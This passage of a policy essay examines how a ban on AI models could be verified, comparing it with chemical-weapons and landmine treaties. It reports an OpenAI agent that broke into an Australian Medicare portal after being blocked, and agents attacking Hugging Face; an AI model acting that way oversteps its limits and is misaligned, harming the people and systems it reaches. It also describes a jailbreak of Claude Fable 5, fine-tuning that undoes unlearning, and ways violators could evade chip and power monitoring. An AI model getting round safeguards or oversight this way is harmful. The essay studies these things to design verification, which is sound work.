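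None of these six governments appears to have declared its weapons in order to keep them. Delay can still help a government that is having second thoughts, and outsiders will find it hard to tell deliberate delay from real difficulty while the excuses are plausible. The best evidence of good faith is steady progress, which Russia and the United States could demonstrate because inspectors at their plants counted the weapons destroyed.

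### Weapons that nobody declared

Some wrong declarations may be honest mistakes. Turkmenistan announced in February 2003 that it had destroyed its mines on time, apart from 69,200 kept for training. Other governments and the ICBL objected that this was far too many, so Turkmenistan agreed to destroy them and invited observers. The observers found that the real number was 572,200. Most of the mines were packed in containers for dropping from aircraft, and Turkmenistan had counted the containers rather than the mines inside them. The treaty's ordinary reporting had not revealed the mistake.

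In 2019, the Gambia discovered 3,000 mines it hadn't known it had. Members of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention agreed that year to destroy any newly discovered mines within six months, according to the convention's *Article 4* page. By June 2024, the Gambia had still not told the other members what it had done with the mines.

Outsiders' estimates are not much of a check either. For years researchers thought China had 110 million anti-personnel mines, but in 2014 China said it had fewer than five million. The difference is nearly twice the number of mines that all the treaty's members have destroyed. China is outside the treaty, so nobody has inspected its depots to see which figure is right.

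Weapons that a government has deliberately hidden tend to be found when it falls. Libya never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but under Muammar Gaddafi it said that it no longer had any anti-personnel mines. When his forces abandoned their depots in 2011, the contents showed that Libya had acquired hundreds of thousands of anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. Libya had also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas, but the new authorities found and declared mustard-filled shells that Gaddafi's government had hidden from the inspectors.

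Syria is the most serious case. It joined the convention in 2013, under pressure from Russia and the United States and the threat of American air strikes, after a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and all of them had been destroyed by January 2016, on a ship and at several plants abroad. This was very quick for a country at war, and judged by the declared stock alone, it looked like a success.

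The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to examine Syria's declaration, which Syria had amended 20 times by October 2024, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR). Only seven of the 26 issues the team raised have been resolved. The other 19 involve "large quantities" of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or whose fate nobody has verified, the OPCW (2026) reported. In 2021 OPCW members took away Syria's voting rights, after the organization found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine.

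The inspectors therefore knew for years that the declaration was wrong, but they couldn't get to the weapons. That changed only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government promised to help. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of bombs and rockets at several sites outside the 26 that Assad's government had declared, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations. In June Syria added these munitions, a production plant and two storage sites to its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions it had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014.

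The search in Syria continues. In early November an OPCW team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA. Land mines, damaged buildings and missing records are slowing the work. Even a government that cooperates can make verification harder. At the Security Council, Greece (2026) brought up reports that someone had removed and destroyed 75 cylinders near Aleppo in January without first notifying the OPCW. The cylinders belonged to a category that covers unfilled munitions and equipment, so they were probably not very dangerous, but inspectors who arrive afterwards have to rely on other people's accounts of what they were.

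A hidden stock can also be too small to find, because some attacks need only a tiny amount of a chemical. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared weapons, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. If Britain is right, Russia kept or made some of the agent while inspectors watched it destroy 40,000 tonnes of other chemicals.

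### Which lessons depend on counting objects

Greece has destroyed nearly four-fifths of its mines, and the rest can injure far fewer people than the whole stock could. AI models are different because one copy of the weights works as well as a hundred, and its owner can copy it again. A company that deletes 99 of its 100 copies makes theft a little less likely but otherwise achieves almost nothing. Targets like the convention's 1%, 20% and 45% would therefore be pointless if they measured the share of copies deleted, though they might still help if they measured the share of companies that had deleted all of theirs.

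The technical causes of delay also come from the weapons being physical. Deleting a file doesn't require a furnace or release toxic smoke, so twelve months is ample time for the deletion itself, and a company that missed the deadline could hardly blame technical difficulty, as Belarus did. It could cite obstacles closer to Greece's, such as customers' contracts for the model or a court order to preserve it as evidence.

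Mines and models are both hard to count. The annex to the example ban lists models by name, so an inspector at least knows which ones to ask about. But a company may declare one backup archive that contains dozens of copies, much as Turkmenistan's containers held mines.

Model weights are easier to hide than chemical weapons. Storing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals takes buildings, vehicles and guards, and leaks leave traces that inspectors can sample. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. The inspectors in Syria were looking for large objects and still needed a change of government, access to witnesses and more than 100,000 documents. People and records could also expose a hidden model, since somebody has to store it and somebody presumably wants to use it.

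The time it takes to find hidden weapons therefore matters. Assad's bombs stayed hidden for more than twelve years after Syria's first declaration. If a company hid a copy of an annex model for that long, the example ban would have expired seven years before anyone found it.

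## Can an AI model or capability be destroyed?

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines what counts as destroying a weapon, but AI bans are often vague about what counts as getting rid of a model. It could mean taking the model out of service, erasing its weights, or removing only a dangerous capability. A company can take a model out of service within hours, and its customers will notice. Nobody can prove that a company has erased every copy of the weights. Researchers are still working out how to remove a single capability, and with many of the methods they have tried, a small amount of further training has brought the capability back.

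The example ban requires withdrawal and then erasure, but not the removal of capabilities, which the department proposed by Sanders and Casar would supervise.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

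On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

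The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, published the log of a script that sent a greeting to Fable 5 about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Amazon's cloud service withdrew both models in every region at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). On GitLab, a platform for software developers, everyone who tried to use Fable 5 in the chat tool got an error, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working.

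On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Counting from 12 June, the controls lasted 18 days and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19, or 20 if 12 June and 1 July both count as full days. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) also gives 19 days, while Bove's headline says two weeks and *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) says three.

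Before the model came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the software company Vercel that Fable 5 was "the same model" as before, so Anthropic had evidently kept the weights throughout.

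It is less clear how much safer the withdrawal made anyone. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including some of its own that stayed in service, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an interest in this result, but the result illustrates that a list of banned models achieves little if unlisted ones can do the same work.

### What customers cannot see

Customers can check whether a company still offers them a model, but not whether its staff still use it. Lutnick's order left Anthropic's American employees free to use both models. His letter of 26 June exempted the company's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The example ban has the same gap, because a company could keep using an annex model for its own research between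 day 90 and the end of the first year. That may be the most dangerous use of the model.

A test like Willison's also checks only the model's name. A company could offer the same weights under a new name, and customers might not realise. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for aliases and routing rules that might still lead to a suspended model.

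An annex that listed models by name and included only Fable 5 would leave out Mythos 5, even though both have the same underlying model. The annex could instead identify the model's weights by a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the annex would also have to cover modified versions.

The government's legal authority was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on export law, but a user who prompts a model and gets an answer never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a release of technology stretches the term considerably, though giving someone access to the weights probably is a release. One customer sued to overturn the order. A law written for AI could avoid this dispute by covering use of a model and access to its weights separately.

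### Why erasure is hard to prove

At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte and would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. The example ban gives holders of annex models twelve months to comply, which is far longer than they would need to make a copy.

An inspector who searches a data centre and finds no weights learns little, because the result would be the same whether the company had erased every copy or moved one elsewhere. Suppose the inspector initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden copy exists, and that a search would have a 10% chance of finding it. After a search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden copy is still about 18%. Ten unsuccessful searches would reduce it to 8%, but only if each had an independent chance of finding the copy. If the copy is on a drive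 in someone's home, repeating the search of the data centre doesn't make finding it any more likely.

It is much easier to show that a particular device no longer holds the model. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) proposed a method for small devices that could in principle work for a drive. The inspector fills the drive with random data and then asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a one-terabyte drive that returns a terabyte of it has no room left for the model. The inspector has to know the drive's real capacity, since a drive with hidden spare space could hold both the random data and the model.

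Shredding the drive is simpler and easier to witness, and a new drive costs very little compared with the value of a frontier model. A company could also keep its weights encrypted from the start and later destroy the key. That would make every encrypted copy useless at once, including forgotten backups. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so someone could have saved an unencrypted copy or the key.

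Custody logs can help inspectors trace copies that have been moved. If a log lists every copy, who had access to it and where it went, an inspector can ask the company to account for each one and investigate any gaps. The log can't include copies made outside the system, though. It is also much more useful if it begins when the model finishes training, because a company that starts one after the ban becomes law has already had plenty of time to make an unlogged copy.

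None of this rules out another copy, and inspectors had the same problem with Syria's undeclared chemical weapons. If inspectors can't find hidden weights, the fallback is to monitor the chips needed to run them.

### Orders to delete models

Despite this difficulty, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair business practices, has ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app developer. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on facial recognition by default for most users and had kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos and videos. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), two lawyers, thought it was the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete both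 improperly obtained data and what it had developed from that data.

The order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information that Everalbum had collected. An AI ban could likewise cover everything derived from an annex model. A company that erases an annex model may still have a fine-tuned version of it or a smaller model trained on its outputs. This rule would cover both, and an inspector could apply it by checking training records instead of measuring capabilities.

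The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is closer to the example ban because it combines deletion with a fixed term. Rite Aid is barred for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same, according to the FTC.

Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing, as Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC’s Rite Aid settlement* explains. Its chief executive also has to certify every year that the company is following the order, according to WRNJ Radio's *Rite Aid banned from using AI facial recognition*. Independent assessors examine the company's information security, but their job does not include searching for surviving copies of algorithms. The FTC therefore relies mostly on Rite Aid's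 own statements that it deleted them.

A signed form confirming deletion is probably good enough for a pharmacy chain, which has little use for a facial recognition system it can't lawfully switch on. It seems much less adequate for a company whose most valuable asset is the model it has to delete. We also can't tell from the settlements how often companies cheat, because a company that kept a copy and signed the form would look the same as one that complied.

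A company can also delete a model and then rebuild it. A LexBlog post on the Everalbum case pointed out that large companies could collect new data and rebuild some models in days or weeks. Replacing a frontier model would take much longer, but under the example ban, the holder of an annex model could destroy the weights on time and train an equivalent one, as long as the new run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

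A later government can cancel this kind of order. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company, following a White House instruction to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*. Cancelling an order can end a five-year ban early, but it doesn't bring back a deleted model.

### Blocking a capability and removing it

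Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the model's hacking ability without removing it from the weights. That is why Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, is much better at hacking. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights could run them without the classifier.

The newsletter *AI #173* (2026) described the Amazon technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to fix some code, and argued that nobody could prevent this without taking away much of the model's ability to program. Anthropic blocked the specific technique, but acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. Removing the skill from the weights instead of blocking its use would probably involve a similar tradeoff.

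Researchers have tried to remove dangerous capabilities from AI models with machine unlearning. They train a finished model further so that it does badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous virology, but about as well as before on everything else. Afterwards the model may score no better than chance on a test of that subject, but it may still have the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to tell whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They used unlearning on a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. They chose the facts so that neither group could be inferred from the other. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so most of that knowledge must have survived in the weights.

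Recovering a capability can also take very little training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) tested eight unlearning methods against a range of attacks and found that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. Each step is one small update to the weights, and a full training run takes many thousands of steps.

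Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights until they fail, but it can only train against the attacks it thinks of. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) found that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such defences.

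### Models that never learned

Filtering the training data has produced more durable results. Developers remove dangerous material before training so that the model doesn't learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), which was more than ten times better than earlier methods applied after training.

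The attack still used little compute by the standards of a government or a large company. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. A single chip could do this in under nine hours at the speed assumed for the example ban. The same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would take 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about half a day on 100 chips. The example ban's limit is about 55,000 times higher than that, and even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires developers to declare only runs above 10^22 FLOP. An attacker could therefore use much more compute than O'Brien and colleagues did and stay well below both thresholds.

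The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. Filtering suits some capabilities better than others. A developer can identify papers on dangerous viruses and leave them out, but a model can learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming material.

Filtering an existing model's training data means training a replacement. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) tests an alternative. The researchers used unlearning on a model, damaged a copy of its weights with random noise, and trained the copy to imitate the model's outputs. The copy learned the permitted skills but much less of the skills that unlearning had hidden. In small experiments on language and arithmetic, the removal was about as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% of the computation.

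Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead prepared for removal while training the model. They steered what it learned from dangerous material into a designated part of the weights, then deleted that part. They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, using biology articles from Wikipedia as the "dangerous" material. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method. This is encouraging, but a trillion-parameter model is thousands of times larger, and frontier developers would have to adopt the method before they train a model.

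A regulator who orders a company to remove a capability can test the modified model by trying to restore the capability with a fixed budget of chips, data and time. If the attempt fails, the regulator knows that the capability is hard to restore within that budget. The company must also erase the original weights, since otherwise it still has the dangerous model, so the problem of proving erasure remains.

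### Why open weights can't be recalled

While Fable 5 was suspended, anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *AI #173* reports that Z.ai pitched it as roughly equal to Anthropic's recent Opus models at programming, but doubts that it was quite so good. Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 because users had to send their requests to computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can run it on their own computers without contacting Z.ai, so Z.ai cannot switch that copy off or add a classifier to it.

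A government can order websites to remove a model and forbid companies to use it. This would stop most businesses from using the model and make it harder for newcomers to find, which may be worthwhile. But it would not remove the copies people already have. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them can put it online again. Some of them will probably live in countries that haven't joined the ban.

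Safeguards for an open-weight model therefore have to be in the weights before release. This makes filtering the training data more useful than unlearning that someone can reverse in 16 training steps. If a dangerous model is already public, a destruction deadline can bind the companies that openly hold it, but it can't stop other people from getting it.

The example ban does not forbid holders of its annex models from publishing the weights before the destruction deadline. A company that resented the ban could put a model online in the second month, and by the end of the year there might be thousands of copies. The ban would need to prohibit publication and transfer from the first day.

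## Can inspectors detect banned AI training or use?

Inspectors who can't find a hidden copy of a model can still look for the chips that would train or run one. If governments let them into data centres, they have a good chance of detecting a training run large enough to break the example ban. They would find it much harder to catch someone running a hidden model on a couple of servers or working on better algorithms with a handful of chips.

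### The size of a forbidden run

Reaching the example ban's limit of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip working for one day), which is 29 days on 100,000 chips or 290 days on 10,000. Anyone who attempts this has to buy, house and power the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 10,000 chips would cost $300 million and 100,000 would cost $3 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 10,000 would draw about 13 megawatts.

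A violator can make the site smaller by using fewer chips, but the training run then takes longer, which gives inspectors more time to find it. About 1,600 chips could finish the run just before the example ban expires, drawing roughly two megawatts continuously for five years.

Chips are also easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which people can copy. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore start counting chips at a small number of factories.

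### Registering and locating the chips

Verification starts with a register in which owners declare their chips. Inspectors then visit the data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips are registered at the factory. Scher and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow, while developers are getting better at splitting one training run between many sites.

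A register for the example ban would have to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors lost track of 1% of 2 million chips and one owner acquired all 20,000 missing chips, that owner could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 145 days. To make sure that nobody could reach that total within five years, inspectors would have to lose track of fewer than about 1,600 chips, or 0.08%.

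Inspectors can detect the loss of 1,600 chips out of 2 million registered ones by checking a random sample. If they pick 3,750 chips at random and ask to see each one, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, such as a repair, so inspectors would need an explanation for each missing chip.

However, sampling works only for registered chips. Inspectors would have to trace the owners and locations of chips sold before the register opened, which Baker and colleagues expect to be a challenge.

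Chips could also report their own locations. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs better security than existing chips have, whereas inspectors could start counting chips in person immediately.

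### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors may know where every chip is without knowing what any of them is doing. The example ban limits the size of each training run, not total computation, so a company with 100,000 chips could legally carry out twelve runs just below the limit every year. Counting chips is enough to clear an owner with fewer than 1,600, but for larger owners, inspectors have to find out which computation went into which model.

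Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that the declared computation took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the known data centres ran nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. A violator will look for the task that inspectors do worst, so excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

The basic method for known sites is compute accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud providers could apply to each customer:

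computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40% sustains 4 × 10^14, the figure assumed for the example ban.

Most of the terms are easy to check against billing records, but utilisation is harder to check. If a company achieves 40% and declares 20%, a run that reaches the limit will look half as large as it is. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable utilisation still needs research. Cloud providers would also have to share their records, because a customer could divide a run among several of them and stay under the limit with each.

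Inspectors can test a developer's declaration of a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors then randomly choose a stretch of training between two copies and rerun it on computers that both sides trust. If they get approximately the same result, the declared run probably took place.

Inspectors also need evidence that the chips did nothing besides the declared run, and power meters can provide some. If the chips used much more electricity than that run required, they were probably doing other work as well. But these measurements are imprecise, and larger sites need more precise meters because the same percentage error can hide more chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 10% error would be enough to hide the work of 10,000, which could reach the limit in 290 days.

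*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current flowing into a chip to check what its owner says it is doing. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 NVL, and they don't show whether the method would work in a data centre whose owner is trying to deceive inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the owner's declarations, but it wouldn't help them find an undeclared data centre.

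### Six layers, three of them ready

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks on its own, so a violator who evaded one would still have to evade the others. Their analysis covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which fits the example ban's training limit quite well.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
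|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | Limited versions exist; reliable ones need research | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Separate devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | Needs research | The best versions require redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and similar signals; trusted computers rerun samples of the work | Needs research | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
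| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely and may get a reward | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors question employees and compare their answers | Ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

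A ban that has to start soon would have to rely on the methods in the top half of the table. These depend on people, and nobody knows how reliable they would be. The technical methods in the bottom half could eventually be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around them until much more research has been done.

Chips that record their own activity would give inspectors the clearest view, because inspectors would not have to infer that activity from outside. But the owner controls the chip and may have years to attack it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security technologies. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing data centres and design them purely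 for security.

Expert estimates of what the hardware will take, collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The optimists may be right about the engineering, but very few people are doing it. IFP, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and called even that a generous count.

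The case for relying on staff to report violations rests mostly on how many people work on a model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. The chances aren't independent, however, since a government running a secret project would choose loyal people and watch them. Teams may also shrink as AI does more of the work, leaving fewer people to report violations.

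### Inspectors in place of instruments

A government that wanted a ban next year could not wait for all this research. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An inspector who can walk into a data centre and count the chips doesn't need chips that report their locations. If the owner lets inspectors see the code for a while, they can learn how the site's power use varies with the kind of work, which makes later power readings easier to interpret.

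Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot only needs to send users text, which takes up little data. In one arrangement that Scher and Thiergart describe, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. They can answer users' questions but can't usefully join a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and network equipment, but not the company's code.

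Physical inspection seems to me the most promising approach for the first years of a ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it needs a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The labour looks affordable. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. If a team of four spent two days a month at each of 1,325 sites, and each inspector worked 200 days a year, about 640 inspectors would be needed.

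Monthly visits are barely frequent enough on their own, because 100,000 chips can reach the example ban's limit in 29 days. Cameras and tamper-evident records would have to cover the time between visits. Inspectors could also be stationed permanently at the largest sites, as nuclear inspectors have been at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

Getting governments to agree to inspections is the harder problem. A data centre may contain military work and model weights worth billions of dollars, which a rival's inspectors may well try to steal. Arms control inspectors have usually worked under escort for this reason. An escort can keep an inspector away from a computer, but the inspector may still learn how many chips the country has and where they are.

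IFP is much more wary of slowing AI than Scher and Thiergart are, but it agrees that a reliable international agreement today would probably require intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections and shutting down data centres. A shutdown is much easier to verify than a limit on training, because an inspector only has to check that the chips are off. With current technology, the drafters of a ban therefore have to choose between rules that are easier to check and rules that disturb lawful AI less.

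### Looking for undeclared sites

All of these methods work only if inspectors know where to go. If a government built a secret data centre with unregistered chips, inspectors would have to find it from the outside.

Inspectors can start by looking for sites that use a lot of electricity. About 7,700 H100s draw 10 megawatts and would take just over a year to reach the limit of 10^26 FLOP, so any single site that could reach it sooner must draw more than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten count at most 1,325 data centres of that size. Inspectors could compare these with the register and ask about any that are missing from it. Infrared satellite images can also help, since they show the heat that a large site gives off.

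Splitting the run makes this search much less effective. If a violator divides 100,000 chips evenly among twenty sites, each site has 5,000 chips and draws only 6.5 megawatts. Smaller sites are also far more common. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. Heavy users of electricity also include factories, and a violator could put the chips inside one.

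Purchase records can help inspectors find a data centre whatever the size of its building. A data centre needs cooling and network equipment as well as chips, and the suppliers know what they sold and to whom. Hiding a site in an unusual way can create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would be hard to see by satellite but might require help from one of the few companies that know how to build one.

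Intelligence agencies would probably do most of the searching. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. IFP wants American agencies to track foreign computing power the way they track nuclear material. Whistleblowers could also help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families, which may matter more than money to someone in a secret government project.

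A tip is of little use unless inspectors can follow it up. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any other member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, even though the OPCW knew for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. An AI treaty could include the same power, but governments might be just as reluctant to use it.

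### Running a model takes very few chips

The example ban's rule against using annex models is much harder to check. A hidden copy of an annex model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fit on thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough.

Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 in total. Chips are less efficient at inference than at training. If each sustains only a tenth of the speed assumed for training, the 16 chips would produce about 320 tokens per second, or 28 million a day. That is far too few for a popular chatbot but could be plenty for a small group of hackers.

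The two servers would draw about 21 kilowatts, less than a six-thousandth of the power that 100,000 chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive pattern of power use at small scales that would reveal such a site. Even the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitoring only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence would reliably detect use on this scale, because it requires so few people.

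If the model runs at a declared site, the problem for inspectors is that permitted and forbidden use look alike from outside. Power readings may help distinguish training from inference, but they won't show whether the chips are running an annex model or an unlisted one of the same size, or whether a user has asked the model to repair software or break into it. To find out, inspectors would need to know which weights are loaded on the chips and what people are asking the model to do.

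AI companies already use classifiers to screen requests for prohibited uses, and an inspectorate could require a similar system. Scher points out that users can disguise their requests, and that a company would find it hard to prove to outsiders that it screens everything. People may also object to a government agency screening what they type, even if a machine does most of the reading. Because a model needs so few chips, this monitoring gives little assurance unless it covers nearly all of them.

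For these reasons, it makes more sense to stop the weights from leaving a secure site than to search for people using them afterwards. Scher and Thiergart recommend this for monitoring inference generally, by keeping the weights in one closely watched data centre with very strong security. This does nothing about copies that left before the ban.

### How long OpenAI took to notice a breach

Even a company with complete access to its own records can be slow to notice misuse. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. When Australian government websites blocked its access to some information, the agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy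 prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reported. The company was reviewing its agents' past behaviour after some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for security tips. Government staff didn't see the email until the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister acknowledged that the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

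OpenAI therefore took 54 days to find the breach and another 30 to report it. An inspector working inside the company might have removed most of the second delay, but not necessarily the first. OpenAI had the records it later used to work out what had happened, but its review covered billions of runs. One bad act among billions is far harder to spot than a month of work by 100,000 chips, so the case is weak evidence about detecting forbidden training and better evidence about detecting forbidden use. Under the example ban, inspectors who relied on a company's own reviews might well not learn that a model had been misused until after the harm was done.

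### Research leaves little trace

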